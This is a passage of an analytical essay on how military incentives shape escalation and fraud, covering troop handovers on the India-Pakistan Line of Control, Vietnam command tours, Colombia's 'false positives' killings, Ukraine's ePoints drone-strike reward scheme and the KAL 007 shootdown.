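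Jacob ranks building bunkers and other defences near the line as the most important cause, ahead of tests of new units. He also bases this ranking on interviews and visits, since the data link only two major violations to construction. Serving officers told him that closer oversight and better communications had reduced incidents started by local commanders, because no post is isolated any more. They may be right about those incidents, though they have an interest in saying that headquarters is in control. Over the same years, total violations rose from 62 in 2011 to 583 in 2014, by India's count.

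Politics explains the largest changes better. India counted 5,767 violations in 2002. After a ceasefire in November 2003, it counted only four in 2004 and no more than 21 in any year until 2008. The two governments were talking in those years. Both armies presumably kept changing battalions, so a handover probably leads to serious firing only when relations are already bad. Jaffrelot (2018), in *Ceasefire Violations in Kashmir*, gives politics more weight than Jacob does. Most of the Pakistanis he interviewed agreed that the other side usually tests a new officer with gunfire, but they also thought that the growing use of mortars needed some political clearance.

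The two views are compatible if local commanders act on what they think their governments will tolerate. Participants in a seminar on Jacob's later book made this point, according to Carnegie India's *Understanding Ceasefire Violations Between India and Pakistan* (2019). They disagreed about whether tighter political control would help, because a party in power might have its own reasons for wanting troops to fire.

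Violations since then have also followed politics. ORF, an Indian think tank, reported 5,133 in 2020, the most since 2003, and about 670 in 2021, mostly before the two armies renewed the ceasefire that February. The line then stayed fairly quiet for four years. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and two days later firing resumed. By 5 May Pakistani troops had fired on eleven nights in a row, according to the Indian account in India Today NE's *Pakistani troops continue unprovoked firing along LoC in J&K amid escalated tensions*. India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought until a truce on 10 May. Indian officials reported new shelling within hours, according to India Today NE's *Fresh ceasefire violations by Pakistan along LoC hours after truce deal*.

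The line has been calmer since, but outsiders still struggle to establish what happens on it. In August 2025 the Indian Army denied press reports of an exchange of fire (India Today NE's *Indian Army denies reports of ceasefire violation by Pakistan in Poonch sector*). In July 2026 the two sides exchanged fire in the Rajouri district. NDTV's *Infiltration Bid Foiled In J&K, Heavy Firing Along LoC In Rajouri* reported that Pakistan started the firing, which lasted nearly two hours, and called it the first major violation since the fighting of May 2025. Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir*, apparently describing the same night, reported that Indian troops fired first, at suspicious movement. In November Indian troops in Poonch fired about two dozen rounds, again at suspicious movement, according to Daily Pioneer's *Army fires around two dozen rounds after suspicious movement near LoC* (2026).

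Either army could measure the effect of handovers from its own records, which include the date of every battalion change and logs of firing in each sector. An analyst could compare firing in the weeks before and after a handover, then check whether it changed by the same amount in neighbouring sectors that kept their battalions. Those sectors would have gone through the same political crises, so any remaining difference would be more likely to come from the handover. An Indian officer told Jacob that units learn of a move about six months ahead. If armies keep to those dates, local tension at the time has little influence on when handovers happen, which makes the comparison more trustworthy.

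### Short commands and going home in Vietnam

The best figures on tour length come from the American army in Vietnam, and they concern casualties, not escalation. Soldiers served there for a year, but officers usually commanded a unit for much less. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints a January 1968 Pentagon analysis of 118 battalion commands, excluding those that ended through death, injury, illness or dismissal. Sixty-nine of the 118 ended within six months. More than half of company commanders left within four months. In peacetime the army required at least 18 months in command of a battalion and a year in command of a company.

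The analysts then compared American deaths in larger fights, in which a company lost at least five men in a day. Battalions lost about 2.5 men a month in such fights when their commander was in his first six months in command, and about 1.6 when he had served longer. Deaths in smaller incidents, mostly from snipers, mines and booby traps, were no lower under experienced commanders. The difference apparently did not arise because the army kept its best officers in command for longer, since those who stayed had lost men at the same rate in their early months as those who left.

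For company commanders, the risk of being killed or badly wounded rose in each of the first four months and dropped in the fifth to about a third of its previous level. Many left just as the job was becoming safer. The analysts guessed that senior officers might have wanted to share the danger fairly.

Thayer also includes objections from the Army staff and the American command in Vietnam. The command pointed out that newer officers had held about 90 per cent of the command time and their units had suffered 93 per cent of the deaths in larger fights, which makes the gap look much smaller. It also found that the totals in different tables did not match, and it questioned whether newer and more experienced officers had faced equally hard fighting. The data on experienced commanders are also limited to 50 months of command and some 80 deaths, from 16 fights at most, so a couple of bad ambushes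 would have closed much of the gap.

The Army staff's main objection, that commanders burn out, has more to do with escalation. After some months, its operations office argued, an officer avoids calculated risks and fights his unit less hard than when he was new and eager, so fewer of his men die. The analysts found no data on burn-out but did not rule it out. If the staff were right, short commands kept the army supplied with aggressive officers. That may suit a headquarters that wants more attacks, but it would be a poor way to staff a tense border. We can't tell from the figures whether the longer-serving commanders had become more skilful or more cautious.

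A short command also left an officer little time to produce results that would help his promotion, and in Vietnam those results were often counts of enemy dead. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr compared the incentives of American soldiers in the Second World War and Vietnam. Soldiers in both wars wanted to go home, but those in the Second World War went home when the war was won, while those in Vietnam went home when their tours ended, whether or not their side was winning. Kerr argued that obeying orders to attack therefore made sense for soldiers in the Second World War in a way it did not for those in Vietnam. A veteran writing in San Diego Reader's *when its over* remembers that towards the end he wanted only to get home alive.

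Kerr argues from incentives and gives no measurements, and the wars he compares differed in many other ways, including how much support they had at home. His comparison does show that a fixed departure date doesn't have to encourage escalation. An officer who needs a success before he leaves may order one more raid, while the men he sends may be trying to avoid the enemy. Lengthening their tours wouldn't give them a stake in the outcome, and it would keep them in danger for longer.

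### Choosing a tour and a handover

Longer tours for commanders and their units reduce the share of time in which retaliation for a unit's actions is likely to fall on its replacement. They also give the other side fewer newcomers to test. If both armies change their battalions every year, a pair of opposing posts goes through twelve handovers in six years, compared with six if tours last two years.

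Longer tours tire units, and it is hard to predict what tired units will do. The American staff officers expected tired commanders to become cautious. Pakistani officials told Jacob that soldiers and even commanders on the line sometimes fire out of frustration with the harsh conditions, although they called this rare. A force can relieve some of the strain without a full handover by giving leave during the tour and rotating companies to the rear while the battalion keeps its sector.

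Long tours can also entrench feuds. Asif Yasin Malik, a retired Pakistani general, said that as a battalion commander he felt bound to kill at least one man on the other side if one of his own soldiers was hit. A battalion that stays longer will have more deaths to avenge. But replacing it may not end the feud, because according to Jacob new units are especially keen to assert themselves at posts with a history of trouble. Familiarity can also lead to restraint, as it did in the trenches of the First World War. It seems better to relieve a battalion early when it has started taking revenge than to shorten every battalion's tour.

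However long the tour, newcomers need to learn what is normal in their sector. In *Soldier Boy*, Barry describes taking over the radios of an Army aviation unit in Vietnam at 19 from a man about to go home. Barry had trained on infantry radios, not aircraft radios. On a border, newcomers may not know the other side's habits. One night in May 2016, a burst of fire came from the Pakistani side in Jammu without the red flare that should have marked it as harmless. The Indian troops judged it an accident and held their fire, but a battalion in its first week might have judged differently.

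A few weeks of overlap between the outgoing and incoming commanders would pass on some of this knowledge. It could also prevent parting shows of strength, if the incoming commander had to agree to any raid in those weeks other than in self-defence. In the earlier example, the outgoing officer expects to gain 1.5 from a raid, but his successor faces the other 75 per cent of the risk, an expected loss of 7.5. The successor therefore has good reason to refuse, but he too may want to make an impression, so headquarters should also have to agree. It must be clear throughout the overlap which of the two is in command.

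Staggered replacement spreads the handover over time, for example by moving companies a few weeks apart and the commander at another time. The opponent then never faces a wholly inexperienced battalion. However, part of the battalion is new for longer, and the opponent may test each company as it arrives. The American army in Vietnam took this approach furthest by replacing soldiers one at a time, and critics have long blamed that system for weak loyalty within units.

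Telling the other side about a handover is more controversial, because it reveals when a post is weakest. Secrecy may achieve little where the opponent can see the post. At Pittal, if the Indian officers were right, the Rangers knew about the new battalion within ten days. A reasonable compromise would be to give no warning but have the outgoing commander introduce his successor to the officer opposite as soon as the handover is complete. The two sides could also agree not to fire or build for the next few weeks. An introduction won't satisfy an opponent who wants to know how the newcomers respond under fire, but it gives the new commander someone to call before he fires back. Four hotlines already operate along the Line of Control. Each handles 50 to 60 messages a month, some of which give advance notice of one side's activities. Jacob recommends more hotlines, regular meetings between local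 commanders and joint procedures, but doesn't propose changing tours or giving notice of handovers. Participants at the Carnegie India seminar wanted structured contact between company commanders in particular.

Evaluating an officer's sector after he has left deals with his last months more directly than any of these measures. Headquarters could review the sector a year later and add the result to his file, before the next promotion board if the timing allows. The review should compare the sector with its neighbours, because a national crisis raises totals everywhere and judging him on raw totals would be unfair. It should also separate what he started from what his successor did, which will be difficult because a successor having a bad year has good reason to blame his predecessor.

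Later evaluation also gives officers a reason to hide bad news. Shukla told Jacob that no commander wants it known that a post was lost under his command, so such losses rarely come out. A commander who expects a review in a year would be tempted to keep more incidents out of the log, so the reviewers would need information that didn't pass through him, such as the other side's complaints over the hotline.

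## Choosing what a unit is scored on

Commanders can rarely tell whether a unit has made a district safer or brought the end of a war closer, so they often reward what they can count, such as enemy dead or vehicles hit. Such a count is a proxy measure, meaning that it stands in for the result the force wants. This causes problems when a unit can raise the count without contributing to that result. Between 2002 and 2008, Colombian soldiers murdered thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat, because such kills earned them leave, money and promotion.

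### How a reward for results also pays for fraud

Colombians use the term "false positives" for civilians killed and passed off as guerrillas. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) extends a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom to explain these killings. In the original model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A steep reward for measured results (a high-powered incentive) then draws effort away from everything the employer does not measure. In the Colombian version, the two tasks are fighting guerrillas and killing civilians, and headquarters sees only a combined total.

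A simplified case needs only a few symbols. Let x be the effort an officer puts into real fighting and y the effort he puts into fraud. Measured success is x + ay, where a runs from 0, if investigators catch every fraud, to 1, if they catch none. Each unit of measured success earns him b, so b is now a rate of reward and no longer the gain from a single decision to fire. Both kinds of effort get harder the more he does, at rates cT for real effort and cF for fraud. He chooses x and y to maximise

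b(x + ay) − ½cT x² − ½cF y².

He adds real effort until the cost of a little more, cT x, equals b, and he adds fraud until cF y equals ab. That gives

x = b/cT and y = ab/cF.

Suppose b = 2, cT = 4 and cF = 2, so that fraud is easier than fighting:

| | Fraud rarely passes (a = 0.1) | Fraud usually passes (a = 0.8) | Fraud usually passes, reward doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effort | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
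| Fraudulent effort | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Measured success | 0.51 | 1.14 | 2.28 |

When investigators are weak, headquarters sees more than twice as much success as when they are strong, although the officer fights no harder. Doubling the reward doubles the effort the officer puts into both fighting and fraud, so fraud's share of reported success stays the same. That share is about 2 per cent when investigators usually catch fraud and 56 per cent when they usually miss it.

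A force therefore cannot fix a bad scheme of this kind by making it milder. If the state gains V from each unit of real effort and loses D from each unit of fraud, its balance is b(V/cT − aD/cF). Changing b changes the size of the balance but never turns a loss into a gain. When a is 0.8, the scheme does net harm as soon as D exceeds 0.625V. When a is 0.1, D has to exceed 5V. If fraud means killing a civilian, most governments would put D far above either figure, so the force should focus on lowering a.

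In the full model, b is the steepness of the scheme's rewards multiplied by how much the officer cares about them. A colonel who hopes to become a general therefore has a higher b than a general under the same rules.

In the full model, fraud can also take time away from fighting. If each kind of effort makes the other harder (a cross-cost of 1 in the example), real effort falls from 0.5 to 0.34 as *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.8, while fraud rises from 0 to 0.63. Officers may also work to keep investigators weak. In the simple version, raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.8 is worth 0.63 to the officer, or 2.52 if the reward doubles. Acemoglu and colleagues add that an officer who dislikes risk may not want weak investigators, because a looser system also makes his results less predictable.

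Some of the civilians whom officers reported as guerrillas might have died by accident in hard fighting. The model provides a way to test this. If accidents explained all of these false positives, weak courts would be associated with more killings of real guerrillas as well as more false positives. If officers were killing civilians on purpose, weak courts would raise the number of false positives without necessarily raising the number of real guerrillas killed.

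### Colombia's false positives

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in August 2002 and made defeating the guerrillas his main policy. The army nearly tripled in size by the end of the decade, and commanders began rewarding combat kills with leave, medals and promotion. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a killing earned 15 days' leave and that soldiers tried to earn it before important holidays.

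In November 2005 a secret Colombian army directive added a list of payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. The money was in principle for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some of them received it. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but set no limit for the rank and file. Units did not need a superior's approval before an operation, and they could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards. The economist Canice Prendergast, whom Acemoglu and colleagues cite, warns against paying for results when the same person diagnoses the problem and cures it. Colombian patrols were in this position because they could decide who was a guerrilla, kill him and write the report.

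Acemoglu and colleagues studied 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Their records of killings came from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that relied on newspapers and local informants, many of them clergy. There was about one false-positive incident a year per 100 municipalities before 2003, 13 from 2003 to 2008, and fewer than one after that. The frequency of incidents in which the army killed real guerrillas hardly changed until 2008.

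To see who responded most to the rewards, the study compared colonels, who still had the hardest promotion of their careers ahead of them, with generals. Colonels were leading brigades because the army had grown so fast that it ran short of generals. The study also compared municipalities with strong and weak courts, judging the courts by how many of the complaints against a municipality's public officials in 1995–1999 concerned court staff.

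False positives rose more where colonels rather than generals commanded the brigade, and where courts were weak. According to the estimates, there would have been 6 to 7 per cent fewer if generals had led every brigade, and about 10 per cent fewer if every municipality had had the best courts. Killings of real guerrillas would have changed by only about 2 per cent in either case. Those killings did not rise with weak courts, which counts against the idea that the false positives were accidents.

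These effects are small beside a thirteenfold rise. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the rewards themselves mattered much more, but they can't test this with the comparison, because the rewards reached the whole country at once, together with a bigger army and a new offensive. They also say that their estimates are not causal effects and that other changes over the period could explain the pattern. Their reading is supported by two facts: the areas had not been diverging beforehand, and the differences disappeared in 2009 even though colonels led an even larger share of brigades by then. The finding on colonels is less certain, because it weakens when the analysis lets each municipality follow its own trend and because hardly any colonels led brigades in 2003 and 2004.

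Colonel Borja, who led a special unit under the 11th Brigade, confessed to 57 false positives. He said the brigade's commander, also a colonel, set killing goals, wanted to top the ranking of brigades and moved out men who missed their quota. When a general took over and investigated, the brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60. The general may have been more scrupulous, as well as less ambitious, than the commander he replaced.

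The country got little security in return. Guerrilla and paramilitary attacks fell no faster where colonels commanded, and the army attacked armed groups slightly less often there. Acemoglu and colleagues call this drop in army attacks paradoxical, and their model does not explain it, because in the model a stronger wish for promotion never reduces real fighting, even when fraud competes with fighting. Courts also got worse where colonels commanded, though that result depends partly on how the analysis treats a few outliers.

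The rewards also made the government's own information less reliable. Its figures implied that more than 50,000 guerrillas had been killed, captured or demobilised from 2002 to 2007, while estimates put the guerrillas' strength at around 15,000. Recruitment could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The known number of victims has grown as investigations have continued. CINEP's deliberately cautious count was 1,513 from 1988 to 2011. The UN human rights office thought there might be as many as 5,000. In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal set up under the 2016 peace agreement, put the number at no fewer than 6,402 for 2002 to 2008 alone. The study's percentages are therefore based on a minority of the killings. The missing killings seem likely to have happened disproportionately where courts were weak. If so, the true effect of weak courts is larger than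 the study's estimate.

American forces had already rewarded units for kills in Vietnam. Acemoglu and colleagues quote histories of the war in which officers set production quotas for enemy dead and kept accounts of debits and credits for each unit. Soldiers with confirmed kills could get three days at the beach, and many counted any dead Vietnamese as an enemy. In one operation in the Mekong Delta in 1968–69, a division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but only about 750 captured weapons. Guerrillas do carry off or hide weapons, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that many of the dead were civilians, but a headquarters that wanted to know would have investigated.

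### Ukraine's points for verified hits

Ukraine runs the largest current scheme of this kind. It began testing the Army of Drones Bonus, usually called ePoints, in 2024. A unit that hits a Russian target uploads video of the strike, normally from two cameras, to the armed forces' battlefield software. Analysts at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, decide whether the target was hit or destroyed and award points. The unit spends the points in an online shop, also run by Brave1, on drones, ground robots and electronic-warfare equipment. The state pays the manufacturer, and the equipment comes on top of the unit's normal supply.

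*What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that units have ordered more than $2 billion of equipment and that items in stock arrive in about eight days. *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (Ukrinform, 2026) puts the value of the National Guard's 1.7 million points in November 2026 at $195 million, which is roughly $115 a point.

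The government changes the number of points a unit earns for each target as the fighting changes. Russia began sending small groups of infantry forward in place of armour, so the government raised the points for killing a soldier from 2 to 6, as BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reported in July 2025, and then to 12 that autumn. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* gave the points for drone operators and prisoners that November, and NDTV later reported the points for wounded soldiers.

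| Result | Published points | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 12 (earlier 2, then 6) | November 2025 |
| Soldier wounded | 8 | May 2026 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | November 2025 |
| Soldier captured with the help of a drone | 120 | November 2025 |
| Tank damaged, destroyed | 20, 40 | July 2025 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | July 2025 |

At $115 a point, a unit would earn about $1,400 of equipment for killing an infantryman and about $14,000 for taking a prisoner. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* reports that the current list is classified, so the prices may have changed since.

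In 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence extended the scheme beyond drone strikes. Its *Updated e-Points system* announced points for snipers, army helicopters and the mobile teams that shoot down drones, plus a multiplier for inventive uses of unmanned systems. Units also earn points for reconnaissance and for moving supplies or wounded soldiers by robot, according to *Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026). On 4 December the ministry said that short-range air-defence units would earn five times the usual points for downing Russia's new jet-powered drones. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* adds that the ministry publishes a ranking of units by score. President Zelensky honoured ten of the highest scorers in January 2026. If rivalry motivates drone crews as it did German fighter pilots, the ranking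 may motivate some of them more than the equipment they get for their points.

Nearly everything known about the scheme's effects comes from the people who run it. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who created it, said in April 2026 that raising the reward for hitting personnel had "paid off" (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits*, 2026). The ministry recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January and 257,264 in October (Averre, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, 2026). But the casualties it attributes to drones did not keep rising with the hits. They peaked at almost 34,000 in March and were 32,739 in September (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). The list of rewarded targets grew in those months, and many of the extra hits may have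 been on Russian drones. The number of hits can evidently more than double without an increase in Russian casualties.

Outside analysts quoted in The Washington Post agree that Russian losses are very heavy and that the exact figures are hard to confirm. But they were judging Ukraine's drone campaign as a whole, and none of them isolates the effect of the points. About 95 per cent of drone units take part, so there are few others to compare them with. The ministry could still learn something by checking whether hits on a target rise when it raises the points for that target, while hits on other targets do not. Even that comparison would be imperfect. Brave1's head says that battlefield conditions made it necessary to raise the points for infantry, so attacks on infantry would probably have risen anyway.

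Soldiers' opinions are mixed. Several told the BBC that the scheme helps to replace lost drones and slightly improves the morale of tired crews. One complained that units spend too much time claiming each other's hits and deliberately strike vehicles that are already disabled. In the model's terms, both are easy ways to raise the score without improving the result. The same soldier thought the idea morally dubious and blamed the habit of turning everything, including death, into profit. Fedorov has called the pricing of lives "pretty much emotionless" and described it as technical work that the invasion forced on Ukraine.

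Mölling, in *Kampfdrohnen per Klick*, raises a more practical objection: a unit in a busy sector meets more targets, so a low score need not mean poor work. The differences also compound, because units use what they earn to buy more drones. Suppose two units have equally good crews and start with 100 drones each. If each drone earns enough to buy 1.1 new ones in a busy sector and 0.9 in a quiet one, after five rounds the first unit has 161 drones and the second has 59. Regular supply softens the effect, and in June 2026 the ministry announced a trial of guaranteed monthly deliveries that would take account of a unit's tasks and the intensity of the fighting.

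### Why Ukraine is not Colombia

Ukrainian units have to show film of the strike to analysts outside their chain of command, whereas a Colombian patrol had to show a body and give an account of the killing. Staging a kill on two cameras is much harder than dressing a corpse as a guerrilla. The Ukrainians' targets are also mostly soldiers of an invading army, in a belt of ground that most civilians have left, while Colombian soldiers were looking for guerrillas who lived among the population.

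Ukraine's ePoints buy equipment for the unit, and Mölling notes that the soldiers receive no prize money, whereas in Colombia individuals were rewarded with leave, cash or a better chance of promotion. Ukraine also awards ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one, partly because it needs prisoners to exchange. A police officer in the Philippines told Amnesty International that his unit earned cash for each suspect killed in an anti-drug operation and nothing for an arrest.

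Some of these differences have narrowed. Since June 2026 Ukraine has also paid soldiers personally, under separate rules. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine offers cash rewards for capturing Russian soldiers and close-combat kills* gives the rates as 15,000 hryvnias ($335) for each close-combat kill confirmed by video and 100,000 hryvnias, shared by the group, for a capture. A capture still pays a lone soldier more, but in a group of seven or more each soldier's share is less than the bonus for one kill. The unit's own commander orders the payment. A commander may also expect a high place in the published ranking to help his career, as the Colombian brigade commander did.

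### Misreporting, unlawful killing and escalation

Critics of kill scores often treat different harms as one, though they need different remedies. When a unit claims a neighbour's hit, headquarters will misjudge both units, but the false claim causes no additional deaths. Requiring better proof addresses false claims but does much less about unlawful killing, because a unit can report an unlawful killing accurately. In one entry from April 2026 that The Washington Post describes, a Russian soldier notices the drone at the last moment, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. The next clip shows his body. The newspaper does not call this unlawful. The laws of war protect a soldier who clearly shows that he wants to surrender, provided that he does not try to escape, and a few seconds of film cannot establish what this man intended. But an analyst who only decides between "hit" and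 "destroyed" will not ask whether he was surrendering. Someone has to be responsible for refusing points for such a film and passing it to investigators.

In Colombia the two harms came together, since murder paid only if the report was false. There, better proof would have saved lives.

A strike can lead to escalation even when it is lawful and accurately reported. A crew might hit a foreign adviser, or a depot just across a border, and film the hit clearly. A simple tally of hits would score that strike as highly as any other.

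There is little evidence that kill scores widen wars. The Colombian study measures murders and attacks inside one country, and its weak result on security concerns whether the rewards reduced violence, not whether they spread it. Colombia did cause an international crisis in March 2008, when it bombed a guerrilla camp in Ecuador and killed a senior commander, but the president had approved that raid. The Vietnam War widened mostly through decisions in Washington and Hanoi. *Ukraine Must Maintain Leadership and Prevail in Every Cycle of Technological Development* (President of Ukraine, 2026) gives Zelensky's January 2026 goal for Russian losses as 50,000 a month. Ukraine's government openly wants heavy Russian losses, so a unit that tries to earn points at the front is doing what its government asks.

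Such scores are still a concern on a tense border or during a truce. A unit that earns its drones through hits gets fewer of them when its sector goes quiet, so it loses something in a local ceasefire that the government does not. Its crews may then look harder for a target that justifies firing. This is an inference from the incentive, and nobody seems to have tested it.

### What a score tells headquarters

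An honestly reported count can still mislead the people who read it. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, distinguish the information a measure provides from the incentives it creates. A measure is informative if headquarters can tell from it what is happening. It creates good incentives if the action that raises it most is the one headquarters would have chosen.

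In one example, the enemy is either weak or strong. The commander knows which and attacks either directly or indirectly. Headquarters sees only the score and will end the operation once it is sure that the true value has reached 10.

| Enemy and attack | True value | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, direct | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong, direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
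| Strong, indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under measure 1, a commander who wants the highest score always attacks in the right way. But the score is then 1 whether the value is 20 or 5, so headquarters can't tell from it when it has won. Under measure 2, he always attacks in the wrong way, but headquarters can tell from the score what he did and which enemy he faced. If weak and strong enemies are equally likely, the average value is 12.5 under measure 1 and only 1 under measure 2. Measure 3 is a compromise under which he chooses the right attack against a weak enemy and headquarters can tell when he has done so. However, it doesn't help him choose an attack against a strong enemy.

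Blanken and Lepore distinguish commanders who pursue the real goal whatever the measure from those who pursue the score. They call these the Second World War type and the Vietnam type, after Kerr's comparison of when soldiers in the two wars could go home. If headquarters is sure it has the first type, it can choose the most informative measure. The danger is mistaking a score-chaser for a loyal commander. Under measure 2, a loyal commander scores 1 only when he has attacked a strong enemy correctly, which is worth 5. A score-chaser can also score 1 by wasting an indirect attack on a weak enemy, which is worth 0. A headquarters that trusts him reads the 1 as modest progress and carries on as before. Blanken and Lepore argue that such over-optimism can prolong a war. To an outsider, it would look like Colombia's impossible totals of defeated guerrillas.

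Blanken and Lepore assume that professional soldiers use everything they are given, so rewards affect only where the effort goes. If so, the smallest medal would steer a soldier who chases the score as well as a large bonus would. Large rewards would waste money, but shrinking them would not reduce the distortion. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, by contrast, halving the reward halves the fraud. The Colombian record fits their model better. False positives existed before 2003, when a successful officer could already expect promotion, but they were far more common under the new rewards. Blanken and Lepore also treat a whole army as a single agent, which hides the difference between a colonel and a general.

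American officers distinguish measures of performance, which record what a unit did, from measures of effect, which are meant to capture what changed as a result. A drone hit is close to a pure measure of performance. In the same speech in which he set the monthly goal, Zelensky told his drone units that Russian losses could not be the only aim and asked them to break supply lines and help control ground as well. Those results are harder than hits to film and to credit to one crew.

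### A checklist for a measure

The following questions draw on these cases and models. No one has tested them as a set.

1. In each situation the unit is likely to meet, which action scores highest? Write out a table like Blanken and Lepore's, however rough. If the top-scoring action in a common situation is one that headquarters would forbid, the measure needs changing before anyone attaches a reward to it.
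2. How would a unit cheat, and how often would it get away with it? Outsiders should re-examine a random sample of claims, including dull ones, and estimate the share that is false. They should gain nothing from a high total. Brave1 devised the Ukrainian contest, checks the claims and runs the shop, so an occasional audit by someone else would be worth having.
3. Does a capture pay each person more than a kill, in practice as well as on paper? The Colombian directive offered money for captures too. But one soldier testified that his colonel, who later became a general, told his men to talk to him about killings.
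4. Is there a ceiling on what a unit can earn from the easiest targets? Colombia limited rewards for leaders, who are hard to invent, and left them unlimited for unknown foot soldiers.
5. Does the score allow for opportunity? Units should be compared with others facing similar fighting, and every unit needs a basic supply that does not depend on its score.
6. Is there a second measure that earns nobody anything? It should be one that a cheat would forget to adjust, as weapons recovered were in Vietnam.
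7. Who gains most from a high score? Start with a small reward, watch the people closest to a difficult promotion, and introduce the scheme in some randomly chosen units before the rest, so that there is something to compare them with.
8. Which targets earn no points at all? Anything that needs political approval belongs on that list, such as a strike across a border or on a third country's forces, because a crew should have no stake in how that decision goes.
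9. Who can stop the scoring, and how quickly? When a truce begins, points for attacks should end the same day and deliveries should continue, so that no unit loses equipment by keeping the peace.

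## Balancing penalties and rewarding restraint

A crew tracking an unidentified aircraft has to consider blame as well as points and medals. Its superiors may blame it for shooting down an airliner or for letting a bomber through. How harshly it expects them to treat each mistake affects how sure it needs to be that the aircraft is hostile before it fires.

### The engagement threshold

Suppose an officer puts the probability that a contact is hostile at p. Firing on something harmless would cost him F, in the form of an inquiry, a lost career or a bad conscience. Letting an attacker through would cost him M. If he fires, his expected cost is (1 − p)F. If he holds fire, it is pM. He does better by firing when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

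p > F/(F + M).

The right-hand side is the engagement threshold.

| Cost of a wrongful engagement (F) | Cost of a missed attacker (M) | Engagement threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 |

At a threshold of 0.1, an officer will fire on contacts that are harmless nearly nine times in ten.

Discipline after a single incident can change the threshold substantially. Suppose F is 9 and M is 1 for a particular force. An intruder slips through, headquarters dismisses the duty officer, and his colleagues conclude that M is now 9. Their threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5. They will now fire on a contact with a 60 per cent chance of being hostile, which they would not have done the day before, although neither their orders nor the enemy has changed.

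The officer's penalties for firing on a harmless contact (F) and for failing to fire on a hostile one (M) should give him the same threshold for firing as the government's own losses from those errors, including losses from the other side's response. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, so making both penalties ten times as harsh doesn't change it. The size of the penalties does affect how hard he tries to identify the contact, because the most he can gain from certainty is the expected penalty of his better guess. If F is 1, M is 9 and the contact is equally likely to be hostile or harmless (p = 0.5), his better guess is to fire, with an expected penalty of 0.5, so he will accept very little risk or delay to find out what he is shooting at. If F is also 9, the expected penalty rises to 4.5, and he will accept more.

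Rewards work in the same way. If he gains H for hitting a real attacker and R for rightly holding fire, the threshold becomes

(F + R)/(F + R + M + H).

With F and M both at 4, a medal worth 8 for shooting down an attacker lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, while a reward worth 8 for rightly holding fire raises it to 0.75. In theory, a force can encourage restraint equally well by punishing wrongful engagements or by rewarding people who rightly hold fire, but in practice it usually finds out about a wrongful engagement and seldom learns that someone was right to hold.

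The formula is least useful when an officer's own life is at risk, because his M then includes being killed, and no court martial can impose a penalty to match that. Better sensors, armour or distance will do more to prevent a mistaken shot than a heavier penalty.

### Korean Air Lines 007 and Mathias Rust

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed hundreds of miles from its route between Anchorage and Seoul. All 269 people aboard died. Soviet air defences in the region had been under pressure since April, when US Navy aircraft flew over Zelenyy, a small island in the Kuril chain. Washington rejected Moscow's protest, but the State Department conceded in papers later published by the National Security Archive (2018) that an aircraft "probably did pass over" Soviet-claimed territory during simulated bombing runs.

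Moscow's treatment of its own officers is less clear. Lepingwell (1991), in *New Soviet Revelations About the KAL-007 Shootdown*, draws on a series of articles in the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* to report that the air-defence units were criticised for laxity and went on high alert. Other accounts say that officers were reprimanded or lost their posts. Raffensperger, in a popular history, describes leaders in Moscow pressing pilots all summer to be more aggressive with intruders. Any of this would have raised M.

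The threshold for using force was already low well before the April overflight. The standing rule was to force intruders to land or destroy them, and in 1978 Soviet commanders had ordered a pilot to destroy another Korean airliner even though he had clearly identified it as civilian. The 1983 shooting therefore can't be attributed to the criticism alone. Lepingwell also says that the tension had eased by late August, though he describes the pressure to act against any intruder as still very great.

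The airliner first crossed the Kamchatka peninsula. Four fighters went up after it but turned back short of fuel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (2013). When it reached Sakhalin island, the air defences had already missed it once, and it would soon leave Soviet airspace again. One commander said the orders were to shoot it down even over neutral territory. Before anyone had seriously tried to identify the airliner, the fighter pilot Gennadiy Osipovich received an order to destroy it. His controllers then cancelled that order and told him to force the aircraft to land. He fired warning shots, but with armour-piercing rounds that the airliner's crew could not have seen. He did not call on the emergency frequency, because he had no time and would have lost contact with his controller. He apparently never came closer than two kilometres.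 Then the airliner climbed, on instructions from Tokyo, and the Soviets took this for evasion.

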